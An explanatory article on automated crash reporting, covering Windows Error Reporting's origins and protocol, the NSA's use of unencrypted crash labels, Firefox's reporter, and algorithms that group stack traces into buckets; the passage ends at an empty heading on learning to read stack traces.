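# Automated crash reporting and the skewed distribution of software failures

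## What is an automated crash report?

An automated crash report is a short technical description of a software crash. The user's computer creates it and sends it to the software's maker, usually after asking permission. The company collects these reports, often by the million, sorts them by likely cause and fixes the most common causes first. Microsoft has run such a system, Windows Error Reporting (WER), since 1999. Apple, Google and Mozilla, which makes the Firefox web browser, run their own. Crash reports are a form of telemetry, which is data that software automatically sends to its maker while in use.

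### Bugs, failures and crashes

Suppose a shopping program calculates the average price of the items in a basket by dividing the total by the number of items, but the programmer forgot that a basket can be empty. That mistake is a bug, a flaw in the program's code. It does no harm until somebody opens an empty basket, which makes the program try to divide by zero and crash. Each crash is a failure. If customers open an empty basket 5,000 times, there will be about 5,000 failures from one bug, which one extra line of code would fix.

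*Debugging in the (Very) Large*, the 2009 paper in which Glerum, Kinshumann and colleagues at Microsoft described WER, makes the same distinction in slightly different words. It uses "error" for a failure, meaning a single event in which a program behaves differently from what the programmer intended. A "bug" is the root cause, in the code, of one or more errors.

A crash is a failure in which the program, or the whole computer, stops. Many other failures seem milder. If the shopping program had shown a wrong price and kept running, that would also have been a failure, and quite possibly nobody would have noticed.

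The most useful part of a crash report is usually the stack trace. Programs are made up of functions, small routines that call one another, and a stack trace lists the functions that were active at the moment of the crash, most recent first. For a simple bug, it can be nearly all a programmer needs. Lawson (2011), in *Your Froyo users are an army of testers*, describes handling one common crash in a phone app by going to the line of code at the top of the trace, working out which value is missing, and fixing it.

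Harder bugs require a minidump, a small extract of the crashed program's memory. It holds the stack traces, the values the processor was working on and a list of the components the program had loaded. A core dump is a much larger copy of the memory, and according to Mozilla's *Glossary*, the minidump's smaller size makes it useful for crash reporting. Once reports reach the maker, software sorts them into buckets, which are groups of reports that probably come from the same bug. The 5,000 empty-basket reports should ideally end up in one bucket with a count of 5,000.

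### How makers learned of crashes before

Programmers were examining the memory of crashed programs half a century before WER. In 1951, when a program crashed on Whirlwind I, an early computer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, the machine displayed its memory contents on a cathode-ray tube as rows of base-eight numbers. An automatic camera photographed the screen onto microfilm, which was ready for the programmer the next morning, according to Glerum and colleagues.

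Adams (1987) headed the group that opened the Whirlwind I to researchers and students, and describes its operation in *A batch-processing operating system for the Whirlwind I computer*. Users shared about 40 hours a week, much of it in the middle of the night, so operators ran the programs while the users were elsewhere. Anyone who wanted extra evidence in case of trouble supplied a "post-mortem request" on punched paper tape, which the operator ran if the program failed. By late 1951 the machine had almost three kilobytes of memory, about as much as a page of text, so reading through a dump was feasible. Because users had to write their own programs, the person who studied the dump on film could also fix the bug.

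Later machines copied their memory to disk. Programmers called the copy a core dump, after the tiny magnetic cores that stored data in computers of the time. Eventually some systems sent their dumps to the manufacturer over telecommunication networks.

With the personal computer, the person who saw a crash was no longer the person who could do something about it. *061. BSoD to Watson*, a chapter of Hardcore Software, the memoirs of Steven Sinofsky, then one of the managers of Microsoft Office, describes how Microsoft learned about crashes from its customers. When a program crashed, Windows 3.0, released in 1990, displayed the words "Unrecoverable Application Error" and an OK button. Windows 3.1 replaced this with the "General Protection Fault", a message that named the program, the component in which it had failed and an address in memory. Customers who telephoned Microsoft read this text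 aloud, and a support engineer typed it into a tracking system. Every month the support department listed all the crashes. Because similar addresses kept turning up, the staff could eventually tell that some crashes were more frequent than others.

That was already a crude form of crash reporting, with people relaying the information instead of a network. It gave developers little information, because an address shows where a program stopped, and the mistake may be somewhere else. Sinofsky's example is a bug in Excel 2.0, the first version of the spreadsheet for Windows. The bug occasionally corrupted a Windows settings file, changing the heading "[Windows]" to "[Sindogs]", a word that appeared nowhere in the code. Testers caught it only after an automated test had created and printed charts for many hours. The cause was Windows drawing code that ran when someone added arrows to a chart and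 printed it on a dot-matrix printer. The code overwrote memory that belonged to the settings. To find such a bug in a customer's office, a developer would have to know what the customer had been doing, what else was running and which printer was attached, and the message included none of that.

A member of Microsoft's Windows team wrote Dr. Watson, a tool that recorded information about a crash in a file. Customers couldn't interpret the file, but it was very useful to developers. In the early years, a support engineer had to ask the caller to restart the computer with Dr. Watson running, deliberately make the program crash again, and email the file. Many crashes are intermittent, so the crash might not happen again. Windows NT, a later and more stable version of Windows, saved the file after every crash, and a company's technicians could retrieve it remotely, but someone still had to decide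 to send it.

Most people never send a developer a stack trace themselves. On Android phones, doing so in 2010 still meant downloading a separate app, recording a log, reproducing the bug and sending the log to the developer. Lawson, who ran into this problem, did not blame users for being unenthusiastic about these steps.

The evidence was thin and lopsided. Microsoft's free telephone support was for retail customers, while employees of large companies had to call their own help desks, so many office crashes probably never entered the monthly list. The reports that did reach developers came from unusually patient or influential people. Glerum and colleagues write that setting priorities among reports from millions of users became "arbitrary and ad hoc", and they contrast the bugs that affect the most users with the ones "hit by the loudest customers". Without a fair count, Microsoft could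 put its effort into the wrong crashes.

### The memo of December 1998

In December 1998, while the Office team was fixing the last bugs in Office 2000, Kirk Glerum, a programmer on the team, wrote a memo proposing a successor to Dr. Watson called DW. He complained that Microsoft made every effort to find crashing bugs before a product shipped and then largely stopped, and he argued that web-based communication could change this. When an Office program crashed, DW would contact Microsoft over the web. If Microsoft had already fixed the bug, DW would help the user install the fix. If not, it would send the stack trace and whatever else the programmers needed.

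The idea grew out of a feature in PowerPoint 2000 that gave users a chance to save their slides when the program crashed. The first server stood under Glerum's desk. Sinofsky writes in Hardcore Software that the team faced more than technical difficulties, because Office had never before connected to Microsoft over the internet and many customers did not trust the company. The team left serial numbers out of the reports and added a screen where users could inspect every byte before sending it.

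The developers used the new tool, by then called "Watson", internally while they were building Office10, the version after Office 2000. They soon noticed that a small share of the bugs caused most of the crashes. They also found bugs in software they had not written. During early beta testing, Adobe released an update to Acrobat that added a toolbar to Office programs, and the toolbar crashed. Crash reports filled its bucket so fast that Microsoft told Adobe about the problem before anyone else did.

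The Windows team, meanwhile, had a tool that could examine a core dump from a crashed computer and identify the most likely cause. The team planned a website where a system administrator would manually upload a dump and receive a list of probable remedies. WER combined this diagnostic tool with the Office team's system, which collected reports automatically but had no automatic diagnosis.

Accounts differ slightly on when this happened. Glerum and colleagues write that WER went into service in 1999 and received its first million reports within eight months. Sinofsky remembers the two halves being joined later, after Office10 was finished, so 1999 may be the date of the Office half alone. The system spread quickly. Other Microsoft teams asked for something similar, and opening the service to everyone proved easier than packaging the server software for each team. By 2009 about a billion computers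 could send reports to WER, and more than 700 outside companies were using it to study crashes in their own products.

WER's builders claimed it was the first system to diagnose reports automatically and use the diagnosis to direct users to an existing fix, which roughly matched the request in the memo. They did not claim to have invented the automatic collection of dumps.

### Other systems, then and now

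Several other organisations built crash reporters in the same years. Mentovai and Ryner (2007), in *Breakpad Crash Reporting for Mozilla*, sorted them by where the analysis takes place. Apple's CrashReporter and Bug Buddy, for the GNOME desktop on Linux, produced the stack trace on the user's machine. WER and Talkback, Mozilla's reporter at the time, sent a memory dump to the software's maker for analysis. Mentovai and Ryner called Talkback "proprietary and unmaintained" and offered Breakpad, a reusable open-source reporter that originated at Google, as a replacement. Breakpad replaced Talkback in Firefox 3.

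In October 2014, Apple released a new version of its Mac operating system that broke the interfaces Breakpad relied on. Google's Chrome browser kept crashing, but its developers stopped receiving reports from the processes that display web pages. Mentovai (2015) admitted in *Introducing Crashpad* that the team was "essentially blind" to an increasing number of crashes until Breakpad's replacement, Crashpad, shipped. A manager who looked only at the number of reports during those months could have concluded that Chrome on the Mac was getting better. According to Chromium's *Project Status*, Crashpad became the crash reporter for Chromium, the open-source project on which Chrome is based, on the Mac in March 2015, on Windows that November and on Android in January 2019.

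In May 2010, Google announced a crash reporting system for phone apps on Android 2.2. In *Android Application Error Reports*, Surazski (2010) promised developers "No more blind debugging!" Users could send a report by pressing a button when an app crashed or froze. A popular app could generate hundreds of thousands of reports, so Google grouped them by probable bug and sorted the bugs by how fast reports were coming in.

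In 2026 WER is still part of Windows, and Chrome uses Crashpad. Mozilla still relies on a heavily patched Breakpad while it writes new tools in Rust. The current system for Android apps is Android vitals. An app may lose visibility in Google's store if its crash rate, measured per daily user, exceeds 1.09%, according to Google's *Android vitals*. Apple collects reports through its App Store and through TestFlight, its service for trial versions of apps. Developers see them in the Crashes organizer, which lists first the crashes that occur on the most devices, as Apple's *About Crashes organizer* explains. Google and Apple have both recently added AI assistants that read a crash report and suggest a fix.

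### The loop and its conditions

Despite their differences, crash reporting systems all support the same cycle. Software on the user's computer detects a crash and reports it. The software maker's servers group the report with similar ones and rank the groups, usually by size. Programmers fix the bug behind the largest group, and the maker distributes the fix in an update. Reports of that crash then decline, and the next most common crash moves to the top of the list.

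For this to work, three things have to be true of the failures:

- They must be frequent, because a ranking by count means little until the same bug has caused failures many times.
- They must set off reports by themselves, because a count that depends on people noticing a problem and writing in measures their patience as much as the software.
- They must be open to attribution, the tracing of a failure to a specific cause that someone can change, because even an enormous bucket is little use to a programmer who cannot tell what to alter.

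## How does a crash on one computer reach the programmer who can fix it?

Suppose that in 2009 a lawyer named Ruth is editing a contract in Microsoft Word on Windows Vista. She deletes a table and scrolls down to a footnote that referred to it. Word tries to read the table from a part of memory that no longer holds it, and crashes. The bug is invented, but the rest of the example follows the route through WER that Glerum and colleagues described that year.

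### What sets off a report

When a program attempts something the processor cannot carry out, such as reading off-limits memory, Windows raises an exception, a signal that interrupts the program. Programmers can write code to handle the exceptions they expect, but nobody expected this one, so it goes unhandled and Word stops. A separate Windows program called werfault.exe then asks Ruth for permission and sends the report. If her computer is offline, the report waits in a queue.

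Windows also creates a report if a program fails to respond to the user's input for five seconds, or if an installation fails. When the whole computer crashes, Windows cannot send a report right away, so it saves the contents of memory to disk and looks for them the next time it starts. Programmers can add their own triggers for a report, such as a task taking longer than it should.

A program that produces a wrong result and keeps running sets off none of these triggers.

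### From an address to a line of code

The minidump from Ruth's crash contains the stacks, the processor's values, the list of loaded components and selected data from each component. A program can run several sequences of instructions, called threads, side by side, and the minidump also includes 256 bytes of code around the instruction each thread had reached. Word's developers can register a few other small areas of memory to include. The minidump leaves out nearly all of the program's code because Microsoft already has a copy.

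The raw crash report is mostly numbers. Programmers name their functions, but the compiler, which turns their code into processor instructions, normally leaves those names out of the finished program. It puts them in a separate file of debugging symbols, which the company keeps.

Suppose Windows loaded the failing component at memory address 5,000,000, and the crash happened at address 5,204,312. The failing instruction is therefore 204,312 bytes into the component. The symbol file lists the positions each function occupies and the line of source code that produced each instruction. Looking up 204,312 might give the function DrawFootnote and line 88 of footnote.cpp. Repeating this for the other addresses on the stack produces a stack trace that a programmer can read.

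The symbols have to come from the same version of the component, since one added line of code can shift everything after it. Microsoft therefore ran a Symbol Server, which held the symbols for every release of every Microsoft program, including test versions and updates. Its internal copies also linked to the exact source code for each component.

Microsoft changed how it built Windows to get better stack traces. To speed up function calls, its compilers had left out frame pointers, markers on the stack that make it easier to work out which function called which. Programmers thought leaving them out was crucial to performance, and restoring them in a 2004 update to Windows XP was controversial. Glerum and colleagues report that omitting the markers significantly impaired debugging, and that extensive tests found no statistically provable benefit from doing so.

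For years, Mozilla could make little sense of Firefox crashes on Linux because it lacked the symbols it needed. Most Linux users install a version of Firefox packaged by the makers of their particular variety of Linux, and Mozilla had no symbols for those versions. Mozilla's *Improving Firefox stability on Linux* describes how its engineers wrote scripts to gather the missing symbols from five of these suppliers. This raised the share of Linux crash reports they could analyse from less than 20% to more than 99%.

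### Four stages

Ruth's computer does not send the minidump straight away. Contact with Microsoft begins with a bucket label, a short piece of text that identifies the program, the component that failed and the position of the failing instruction within it. (The next section explains how WER computes labels.) There are up to four stages:

1. The computer sends the label over an ordinary, unencrypted web connection and checks whether Microsoft needs more data.
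2. If Microsoft does, the computer opens an encrypted connection and receives a list of what to collect.
3. It compresses the data into a single file and uploads it, again with encryption.
4. It confirms that the upload is complete and requests any known solution.

In over 90% of reports, the computer sent only the label. If 5,000 people hit the footnote bug in a month, Microsoft needs to know the number of crashes, but it doesn't need 5,000 nearly identical minidumps. By default, WER tried to collect three memory dumps per bucket every 30 days, so about 4,997 of the 5,000 computers would send only the label. Such a report "just increments its count", according to a later version of the paper by Glerum and colleagues.

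This saving depends on the skewed distribution of failures. If each of the 5,000 crashes had come from a different bug, nearly all would have needed an upload.

Microsoft also designed the label stage to need very little computing. A computer sent a label by requesting a small, fixed web page, which a server could supply without consulting a database. The servers kept ordinary logs of these requests, and once a day another program counted the entries and added each server's totals to the database in a single update. The servers didn't need to store anything about a computer between stages.

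The whole service ran on about 60 servers, and Microsoft had built it to process well over 100 million reports a day. That is an average of about 1,200 a second, or 60 a second for each of the 20 servers that received them. This capacity exceeded the usual traffic because Microsoft wanted room for sudden surges. In February 2007, for example, a malicious program called Renos made the Windows desktop crash and restart in an endless loop. Reports from infected computers climbed from zero to almost 1.2 million a day, and a single computer sent 27,000.

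### Getting more data from the next computer

Sometimes a minidump doesn't contain enough information to explain a crash. The one from Ruth's computer shows that Word was drawing a footnote when it tried to access a table that no longer existed. It may not show why the footnote still referred to the table, because it leaves out most of the memory in which Word keeps its documents.

A programmer who needs more data can file a request on WER's website. The service then deletes the fixed web page for that bucket, so the next computer to send the label no longer gets the standard reply that ends the exchange. Instead, it goes on to the second stage and receives the list of data the programmer requested. This can include the program's entire memory, a log file, the program's settings or entries from the computer's record of recent events. Glerum and colleagues call this progressive data collection.

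Such requests were fairly common. At one point, WER had 1,503 buckets with a one-off request for full memory dumps and 349 with a request for system information such as event logs. One team collected 100,000 dumps for a single bucket to understand why its program kept freezing.

WER could also switch on extra monitoring for the next time a program ran. To find a memory leak, in which a program keeps reserving memory and never releases it, Windows would record which functions had reserved each block. When the program closed, Windows would find and report any blocks that the program could no longer reach. This monitoring slows a program down, so it makes sense to use it on only a few computers where there is already reason to suspect a leak.

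It matters that the request goes to whichever computer hits the bug next, because Ruth might not have another crash for a long time. In a 30-day trial of Microsoft's web browser MSN Explorer with 3.6 million users, fewer than 1% had any failure, and fewer than a quarter of those had a second one of any kind. But if thousands of other people have the same bug, one of them will probably run into it soon.

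The method works less well for a bug that affects very few people, since months may pass before another computer hits it. Microsoft had this problem with crashes of the whole system. Windows XP normally saved only a minidump, and if Microsoft then asked for more, that computer might never crash in the same way again. Vista saved a complete dump of the memory used by the core of the system and sent only a minidump extracted from it, so the rest was still on the disk if Microsoft wanted it.

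### Sending users to a fix

WER alerted programmers only when a bucket had collected enough reports and did not match an already solved problem. Suppose the footnote bug meets both conditions. A programmer on the Word team sees a bucket with 5,000 reports, opens one of the minidumps, goes to line 88 and writes a fix, which Microsoft puts in an update. The team then links the bucket to a web page about the update. The next person who has Ruth's crash and hasn't installed the update can go straight to that page.

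In 2009, 47% of reports of kernel crashes, which are crashes in the core of Windows that bring down the whole computer, led to a software update or a workaround. Many users were running old software without realising it. For nearly half of these reports, then, a remedy already existed and only had to reach the user.

The figure counts how often WER pointed users to a remedy, and some users will have ignored the advice or found that it did not help. The advice could also be very general. For example, WER sent everyone who had any problem with the original release of Word 2003 to the latest collection of Office updates, whether or not it fixed their particular crash. The same percentage may not hold for ordinary programs, since only 175 of the more than 700 outside companies that used WER had registered any solutions.

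### Documents in memory

A memory dump is useful because it shows what the program was working on, which in Ruth's case was a confidential contract. The data that Microsoft requests could easily include some of the contract's text. Glerum and colleagues acknowledged that WER could not find and remove personal information in a dump. Instead, Microsoft collected as little memory as it could and allowed its staff to use the reports only for debugging and improving programs.

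WER also asked first. Every request for consent had "no" as its default answer, so a user who pressed Enter without reading the message sent nothing. Users could also make a permanent choice either way. (How many agreed, and how this distorts the counts, is a matter for a later section.)

On an office computer, the choice might not be Ruth's. A feature called Corporate Error Reporting let administrators switch reporting off, leave it to the employee or make it compulsory. They could also collect the reports on the company's own server and pass on some, all or none of them to Microsoft. A law firm might well prefer this. The reports can also help a company detect attacks, because an attempt to exploit a flaw often fails and crashes the program instead. Dark Reading's *How Windows 'Crash Dumps' Aid Defenders* describes a system that searched a company's reports for such crashes. According to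 the head of the firm that built it, the system detected about 80% of attacks.

### The NSA and the unencrypted label

Microsoft left the label unencrypted because this was cheaper and because WER's designers believed the label contained no customer data. In December 2013 the German magazine Der Spiegel reported, in a passage quoted in Schneier (2017), *NSA Collects MS Windows Error Information*, that the US National Security Agency was using it to monitor target computers. Agents could enter a computer's internet address in a database and receive an alert whenever the computer crashed and its user saw the prompt to send a report. In a presentation, the NSA called this a "neat way" to gain "passive access", which meant reading what a computer sends without tampering with it. One of the agency's slides showed a mock Windows error message warning that a foreign intelligence service might intercept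 the report.

Microsoft replied that it did not give any government "direct or unfettered access" to customers' data, according to CBS News' *Microsoft responds to report NSA snooped in Windows*. The reply did not really address the problem, since anyone able to tap the connection would not need Microsoft's help.

Der Spiegel thought that intercepting crash reports had little practical importance. Alex Watson of the security company Websense disagreed, according to TechCentral.ie's *Unencrypted Windows crash reports a ‘significant advantage’ for hackers, spies* (2014). Watson had found that Windows also sent unencrypted reports when nothing had crashed. Plugging in a phone, for example, triggered a report with the phone's make, the computer's model, the Windows version and a unique identifier for the machine. Watson thought that an eavesdropper at a café would learn little from this, but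 that an agency with taps at internet providers could map an organisation's computers and see which ones lacked security updates. WER's designers were right that the labels held no documents, but the reports still revealed details about a machine that can be sensitive.

Schneier, a writer on computer security, was more interested in what a large collection of reports could reveal about Windows itself. He argued that Microsoft has no incentive to examine a problem until it affects many users, whereas a spy agency would value a rare crash that exposed a flaw nobody else had noticed. A former Microsoft employee agreed in a comment that the reports were very helpful for finding unknown flaws, but denied that Microsoft waited for problems to spread. Glerum and colleagues had mentioned a team at Microsoft that spent five years searching WER reports for signs of attacks on unknown flaws. Still,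 Schneier's objection applies to any system that ranks bugs by how often they occur, because a crash that happens twice will never reach the top of the list, however dangerous the flaw behind it.

Microsoft has since closed the leak, although accounts differ on when. Dark Reading wrote that Windows 8 still sent the first message unencrypted, while the former employee dated full encryption to "Windows 8 or 10". Microsoft's current guide for administrators, *Windows Error Reporting and Windows diagnostics enablement guidance*, lists only encrypted connections. These connections also use certificate pinning, meaning Windows accepts only particular digital certificates from the server, which makes it much harder for an eavesdropper to pose as Microsoft.

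The consent rules have changed as well. Microsoft's *Diagnostics, feedback, and privacy in Windows* now divides data into "required" and "optional". Information that an app has crashed or frozen is required, so Windows sends it even if the user declines to send optional data. Microsoft collects the memory dump only with further permission, and warns that the dump may unintentionally include parts of a file the user had open. In 2009 Ruth could have refused to send even the label, and her computer would have blanked out its serial numbers. Today the data includes one or more identifiers that can help Microsoft recognise an individual user on an individual device.

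### How Firefox does it now

Firefox also reports crashes in two stages. When the browser crashes, it writes a minidump and a second file with details such as the time since the last crash. It then extracts the stack trace on the user's own computer, a step that WER left to Microsoft's servers. According to Mozilla's *Crash Reporter*, Firefox sends basic information about the crash in a small message called a crash ping before asking the user whether to send the full report. If the user says no, Firefox deletes the minidump.

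Firefox sends the ping automatically unless the user has opted out of data collection, according to Mozilla's *Unsent crash reports in Firefox*. The full report requires consent because it may contain personal information, and the setting that sends full reports automatically is off by default, according to Mozilla's *Crash reports in Firefox for Desktop*.

Full reports go to a server called the collector, which accepts some and rejects others. A second program, the processor, uses the symbols to produce a readable stack trace and computes a crash signature, Mozilla's equivalent of a bucket label. Programmers then search the results on a website called Crash Stats. Much of this information is public, but Mozilla's *Overview* says that only people with special permission can see sensitive details such as the address of the web page the user was visiting.

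The newest part resembles WER's data requests. Some Firefox components run in the background and restart by themselves after a crash, so the user never sees a message and Mozilla rarely receives a full report. Asking about every such crash would annoy people and is unnecessary. A stack trace is often enough, and even when more detail is useful, "you usually don't need very many reports", as an engineer writes in Mozilla's *Crash Reports On-Demand*.

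Mozilla now publishes a list of the crash reports it wants, identifying each by its hash, a short code computed from the report's contents. If Firefox finds an unsent report on the user's disk whose hash is on the list, it asks the user for permission to send it. With WER, Microsoft normally had to wait for another computer to hit the bug, whereas Mozilla can request a report from a computer that already has. This should help with crashes so rare that Mozilla can't count on another one, provided the user agrees to send the report.

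The engineers were cautious about how many people to ask. One worried about news articles on users tired of constant prompts, and about people choosing never to send reports. Mozilla's *Crash report on demand documentation on SUMO* estimates that about 5,000 users might see the request at any one time once the feature reaches the standard version of Firefox. Mozilla switched the feature on in late 2025 for Nightly, the test version that changes every day. The task of extending it to everyone else, *Enable crash reports on demand*, was still open that December.

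## How does software decide that two crashes come from the same bug?

Each of the 5,000 reports of Ruth's footnote bug described one crash on one computer without naming the bug, so WER had to work out that they belonged together. People could not do this by hand. Firefox at one time received 13,000 crash reports an hour, and Muller Rodrigues, Khvorov and colleagues (2022) calculated in *TraceSim* that a "superhuman" who sorted one report a second would need about 3.6 hours to sort an hour's reports.

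### Splitting and lumping

Glerum and colleagues describe the ideal as a one-to-one match between bugs and buckets. Software can fall short by splitting the reports of one bug across several buckets or by lumping the reports of several bugs into one.

If WER splits the footnote bug into 50 buckets of 100 reports each, the bug ranks much lower, even though it crashes Word just as often. Splitting also wastes work. Bartz, Stokes and colleagues pointed out in *Finding Similar Failures Using Callstack Similarity* (2008) that Microsoft assigned its most frequent problems to developers in turn, so two people could investigate the same bug.

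If WER puts the footnote bug and another bug in the same bucket, a programmer might open three minidumps that all come from the footnote bug and not learn about the other. Glerum and colleagues were not very worried about this, because once the programmer fixes the footnote bug, the other bug's reports keep arriving and soon dominate the bucket.

Software that sorts crash reports into buckets can put different bugs in one bucket or split one bug across several, and avoiding one mistake tends to cause the other. Microsoft had "expanding" rules, which create more buckets to keep different bugs apart, and "condensing" rules, which merge buckets that probably share a bug.

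### What goes into a label

WER first groups crashes provisionally by bucket label, which the user's computer works out. A typical label contains the name, version and build time of both the program and the failed component, along with the position of the failing instruction (the offset). In Ruth's label, the offset would be 204,312.

Two crashes share a bucket only if all of these match exactly. This rule separates different bugs fairly well, because they rarely crash at the same instruction. But it easily splits a single bug across several buckets. If DrawFootnote reads the missing table on line 88 for some documents and on line 91 for others, one bug gets two buckets. If Microsoft releases an update to Word without fixing the bug, the version number changes and a new bucket starts from zero.

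WER has special rules for asserts and freezes. Programmers often write asserts, which are checks that report a failure when something that should be impossible happens. A program can give each assert a permanent tag, which WER uses in the label instead of the position, so the bucket stays the same when the code around the assert moves. When a program freezes, Windows tries to follow the chain of threads that are waiting for one another until it finds the one holding up the rest. Windows XP couldn't do this, so WER put every freeze of a given version of a program into a single bucket, even when different bugs caused them.

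In one sample, 300 million reports produced 25 million buckets, or one for every 12 reports. Glerum and colleagues measured how much each labelling rule contributed to the number of buckets. The offset accounted for 68% of the buckets, and the component name, the next largest contributor, accounted for 9%.

### Choosing a function to blame

When a report includes a minidump, Microsoft's servers can group it more accurately. They run !analyze, an extension of the Windows debugger, which may move the report to a different bucket. In 2009 !analyze had about 100,000 lines of code and some 500 rules, which Microsoft's programmers had worked out from experience. They were adding about one rule a week. One rule replaces the position in the component with the name of the function, which doesn't change when code elsewhere in the component shifts.

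The most important rules determine which function to blame. The function at the top of the stack trace, where the program stopped, is often not the one at fault. Suppose that in another version of Ruth's crash, DrawFootnote passes the address of the missing table to a Windows function, which passes it to memcpy, a standard routine that copies memory. The crash happens in memcpy, even though memcpy worked correctly. Blaming memcpy would group this bug with thousands of others.

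To avoid this, !analyze gives each frame, or entry in the stack trace, a priority from 0 to 5:

- 0 for functions that are never the root cause, such as memcpy
- 1 for the core of the operating system
- 2 for core drivers, which control hardware
- 3 for other Windows code
- 4 for most other functions, including those of ordinary programs
- 5 for functions known to have caused a failure, such as one that has just triggered an assert

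The software starts with the most recent stack frame and works backwards. It selects a frame only if its priority is higher than that of every more recent frame.

| Frame | Function | Priority | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (most recent) | memcpy | 0 | Starting point |
| 1 | DrawText (Windows) | 3 | Higher than 0, so selected |
| 2 | DrawFootnote (Word) | 4 | Higher than 0 and 3, so it replaces DrawText |
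| 3 | DrawPage (Word) | 4 | Only equals DrawFootnote, so not selected |
| 4 | StartThread (core of Windows) | 1 | Lower, so not selected |

The algorithm blames DrawFootnote. In effect, it picks the most recent frame among those with the highest priority in the trace. If DrawPage had triggered an assert, it would have had a priority of 5 in that trace, and the algorithm would have blamed it instead.

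Microsoft has a practical reason to trust the Windows kernel more than other companies' programs, even if doing so may look self-serving. A great many crashes pass through core Windows code on their way to the top of the stack, so blaming that code by default would group together bugs from many different programs. The algorithm can still be wrong, most obviously when the function that caused the crash is no longer on the stack, a case covered in a later section.

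Other rules in !analyze identify crashes that no programmer could fix. For example, one compares the code in the minidump with Microsoft's copy. If a single bit differs, the computer probably has faulty memory.

### How often WER was wrong

Glerum and colleagues tested the grouping on reports from an early version of Office 2010 that 9,000 people inside Microsoft had installed. They counted the reports that WER had put in any bucket other than the main one for that bug, and the reports in buckets that held only one report.

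| Program | Reports in a second bucket | Reports in a one-hit bucket | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outlook | 7.7% | 10.0% | 17.7% |
| Excel | 17.2% | 4.4% | 21.6% |
| Word | 19.3% | 8.8% | 28.1% |
| PowerPoint | 30.6% | 6.2% | 36.8% |

Glerum and colleagues treat the totals as an upper limit on splitting, but both parts are uncertain. They assume that every one-hit bucket is a grouping mistake, because ten years of large samples had taught them that "real bugs are always encountered more than once". That is plausible for a program with a hundred million users. With 9,000 users, a bug that affects one person in 10,000 could easily turn up exactly once, so the one-hit figures are probably too high. The second-bucket figures may be too low. Programmers found these mistakes when they opened another bucket and recognised a bug they had already seen, so a bucket that nobody opened could not add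 to the count. (Splitting also affects how skewed the distribution of failures appears, which is a matter for the next section.)

Lumping seems to have been much rarer. Microsoft kept the minidumps of all kernel crashes for six months, so whenever it improved the rules it could rerun !analyze and see which reports changed buckets. Over a year and a half, no more than 3.7% of any month's reports moved. But this test covers only kernel crashes, and it finds only the mistakes that a new rule corrects.

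Crashes at different points in the same function often have the same cause. Programmers could therefore limit the damage from splitting by adding up the crashes in all of each function's buckets. They would then start with the function that had the highest total rather than with the largest bucket.

### One extra frame

A stack trace contains more information to compare than a label does. The simplest method is to hash each trace and group those with identical hashes. Some tools hash the whole trace, and others hash only the top few frames.

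Suppose Ruth's colleague hits the footnote bug in a document with two columns, so Word calls one more function on the way.

| Ruth's trace | Her colleague's trace |
|---|---|
| DrawFootnote | DrawFootnote |
| | DrawColumn |
| DrawPage | DrawPage |
| ScrollWindow | ScrollWindow |
| HandleInput | HandleInput |
| Main | Main |

The hashes of the two traces are completely different. Hashing only the top three frames doesn't help, because DrawColumn is one of them. Hashing only the top frame would group the two crashes together, but it would also group them with crashes in DrawFootnote caused by other bugs.

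An alignment method can leave a gap opposite DrawColumn and match everything else. A common score for the result is edit distance, the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn one sequence into the other. Here, one insertion is enough. Dividing that by the length of the longer trace gives 1/6, or about 0.17, on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (entirely different).

*Stack Trace-Based Crash Deduplication with Transformer Adaptation* (Al Mamun, Uddin and colleagues, 2025) describes two reports about Eclipse, a tool for programmers, that developers had marked as the same bug. The stack traces follow the same path except for an extra call in one, after which the next ten frames are identical.

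They also found a pair of reports that plain edit distance would get wrong. The two reports share an error type, a top frame and a run of 27 identical frames further down. They differ just below the top, where each trace passes through a different Eclipse editor. Developers had assigned the reports to different bugs. The 27 shared frames were general-purpose code that any editor might use, so they give very little evidence about the cause.

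### Deciding which differences matter

Bartz and colleagues tried to learn from Microsoft's developers how much each kind of difference should count. They took 327 pairs of crashes or freezes that WER had kept apart but a developer had marked as duplicates, and 327 pairs that were probably unrelated. They then fitted a penalty for each edit to these examples, on a scale where the average penalty was 1. Substituting a frame from a different component had a penalty of 2.44, a different function in the same component 0.25, and a different offset within the same function 0. Offsets multiplied WER's buckets more than any other factor, but offset differences within a function didn't help distinguish duplicates from other pairs.

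The fitted model identified about 80% of the duplicates, and more than 95% of the pairs it flagged were duplicates. But half of the pairs in the test were duplicates. In a search through a million or more problems, almost every pair is unrelated, so a much larger share of the model's matches would be false.

*ReBucket* (Dang, Wu and colleagues, 2012) gives more weight to functions near the top of the stack and to functions at similar depths in both traces. Each matched function adds e^(−c·d) × e^(−o·s) to the score, where d is its distance from the top in whichever trace has it higher, s is the difference between its two positions, and c and o are adjustable settings. If c and o are both 1, DrawFootnote, at the top of both traces, adds 1 to the score for Ruth's and her colleague's crashes. DrawPage, one place from the top in one trace and two in the other, adds e^(−2), or about 0.14. ReBucket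 then divides the total by a number that depends on the length of the shorter trace.

To turn similarity scores into buckets, ReBucket starts with each trace in its own bucket and repeatedly merges the two closest buckets. It stops when the distance between the closest two exceeds a limit. It measures the distance between two buckets by their least similar pair of traces, one from each bucket, which prevents a chain of small differences from joining traces that have little in common.

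On five Microsoft products, ReBucket's average F-measure was about 0.88. The F-measure is a score from 0 to 1 that falls when a method splits crashes from one bug into separate buckets or lumps crashes from different bugs together. A Microsoft product team reviewed 20 of the buckets and judged only 70% of them very meaningful.

Vasiliev, Koznov and colleagues (2020) introduced TraceSim, which the 2022 paper of the same name later extended. It combines edit distance with two weights. The first depends on a frame's position in the trace. In the simplest setting, the top frame has a weight of 1, the second 1/2, the third 1/3 and so on. Inserting DrawColumn, which is second in its trace, therefore adds 0.5 to the distance. The weights of all the frames in both traces add up to 4.73, so the similarity is 1 − 0.5/4.73, or 0.89. It would have been 0.79 if the extra frame had been at the top and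 0.96 if it had been at the bottom.

The second weight depends on how rare the frame is. TraceSim takes the logarithm of the total number of traces divided by the number that contain the frame. For a function like Main, which is in every trace, this is log 1, or zero, so TraceSim gives the frame little weight. This discounts general-purpose code such as the 27 shared frames in Eclipse.

Vasiliev and colleagues tested TraceSim on crash reports from JetBrains, a company that makes programming tools. Given one random pair of duplicate reports and one random pair of non-duplicates, TraceSim gave the duplicates the higher score 79% of the time, compared with 68% for plain edit distance and 50% for random guessing.

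### Learning to read stack traces

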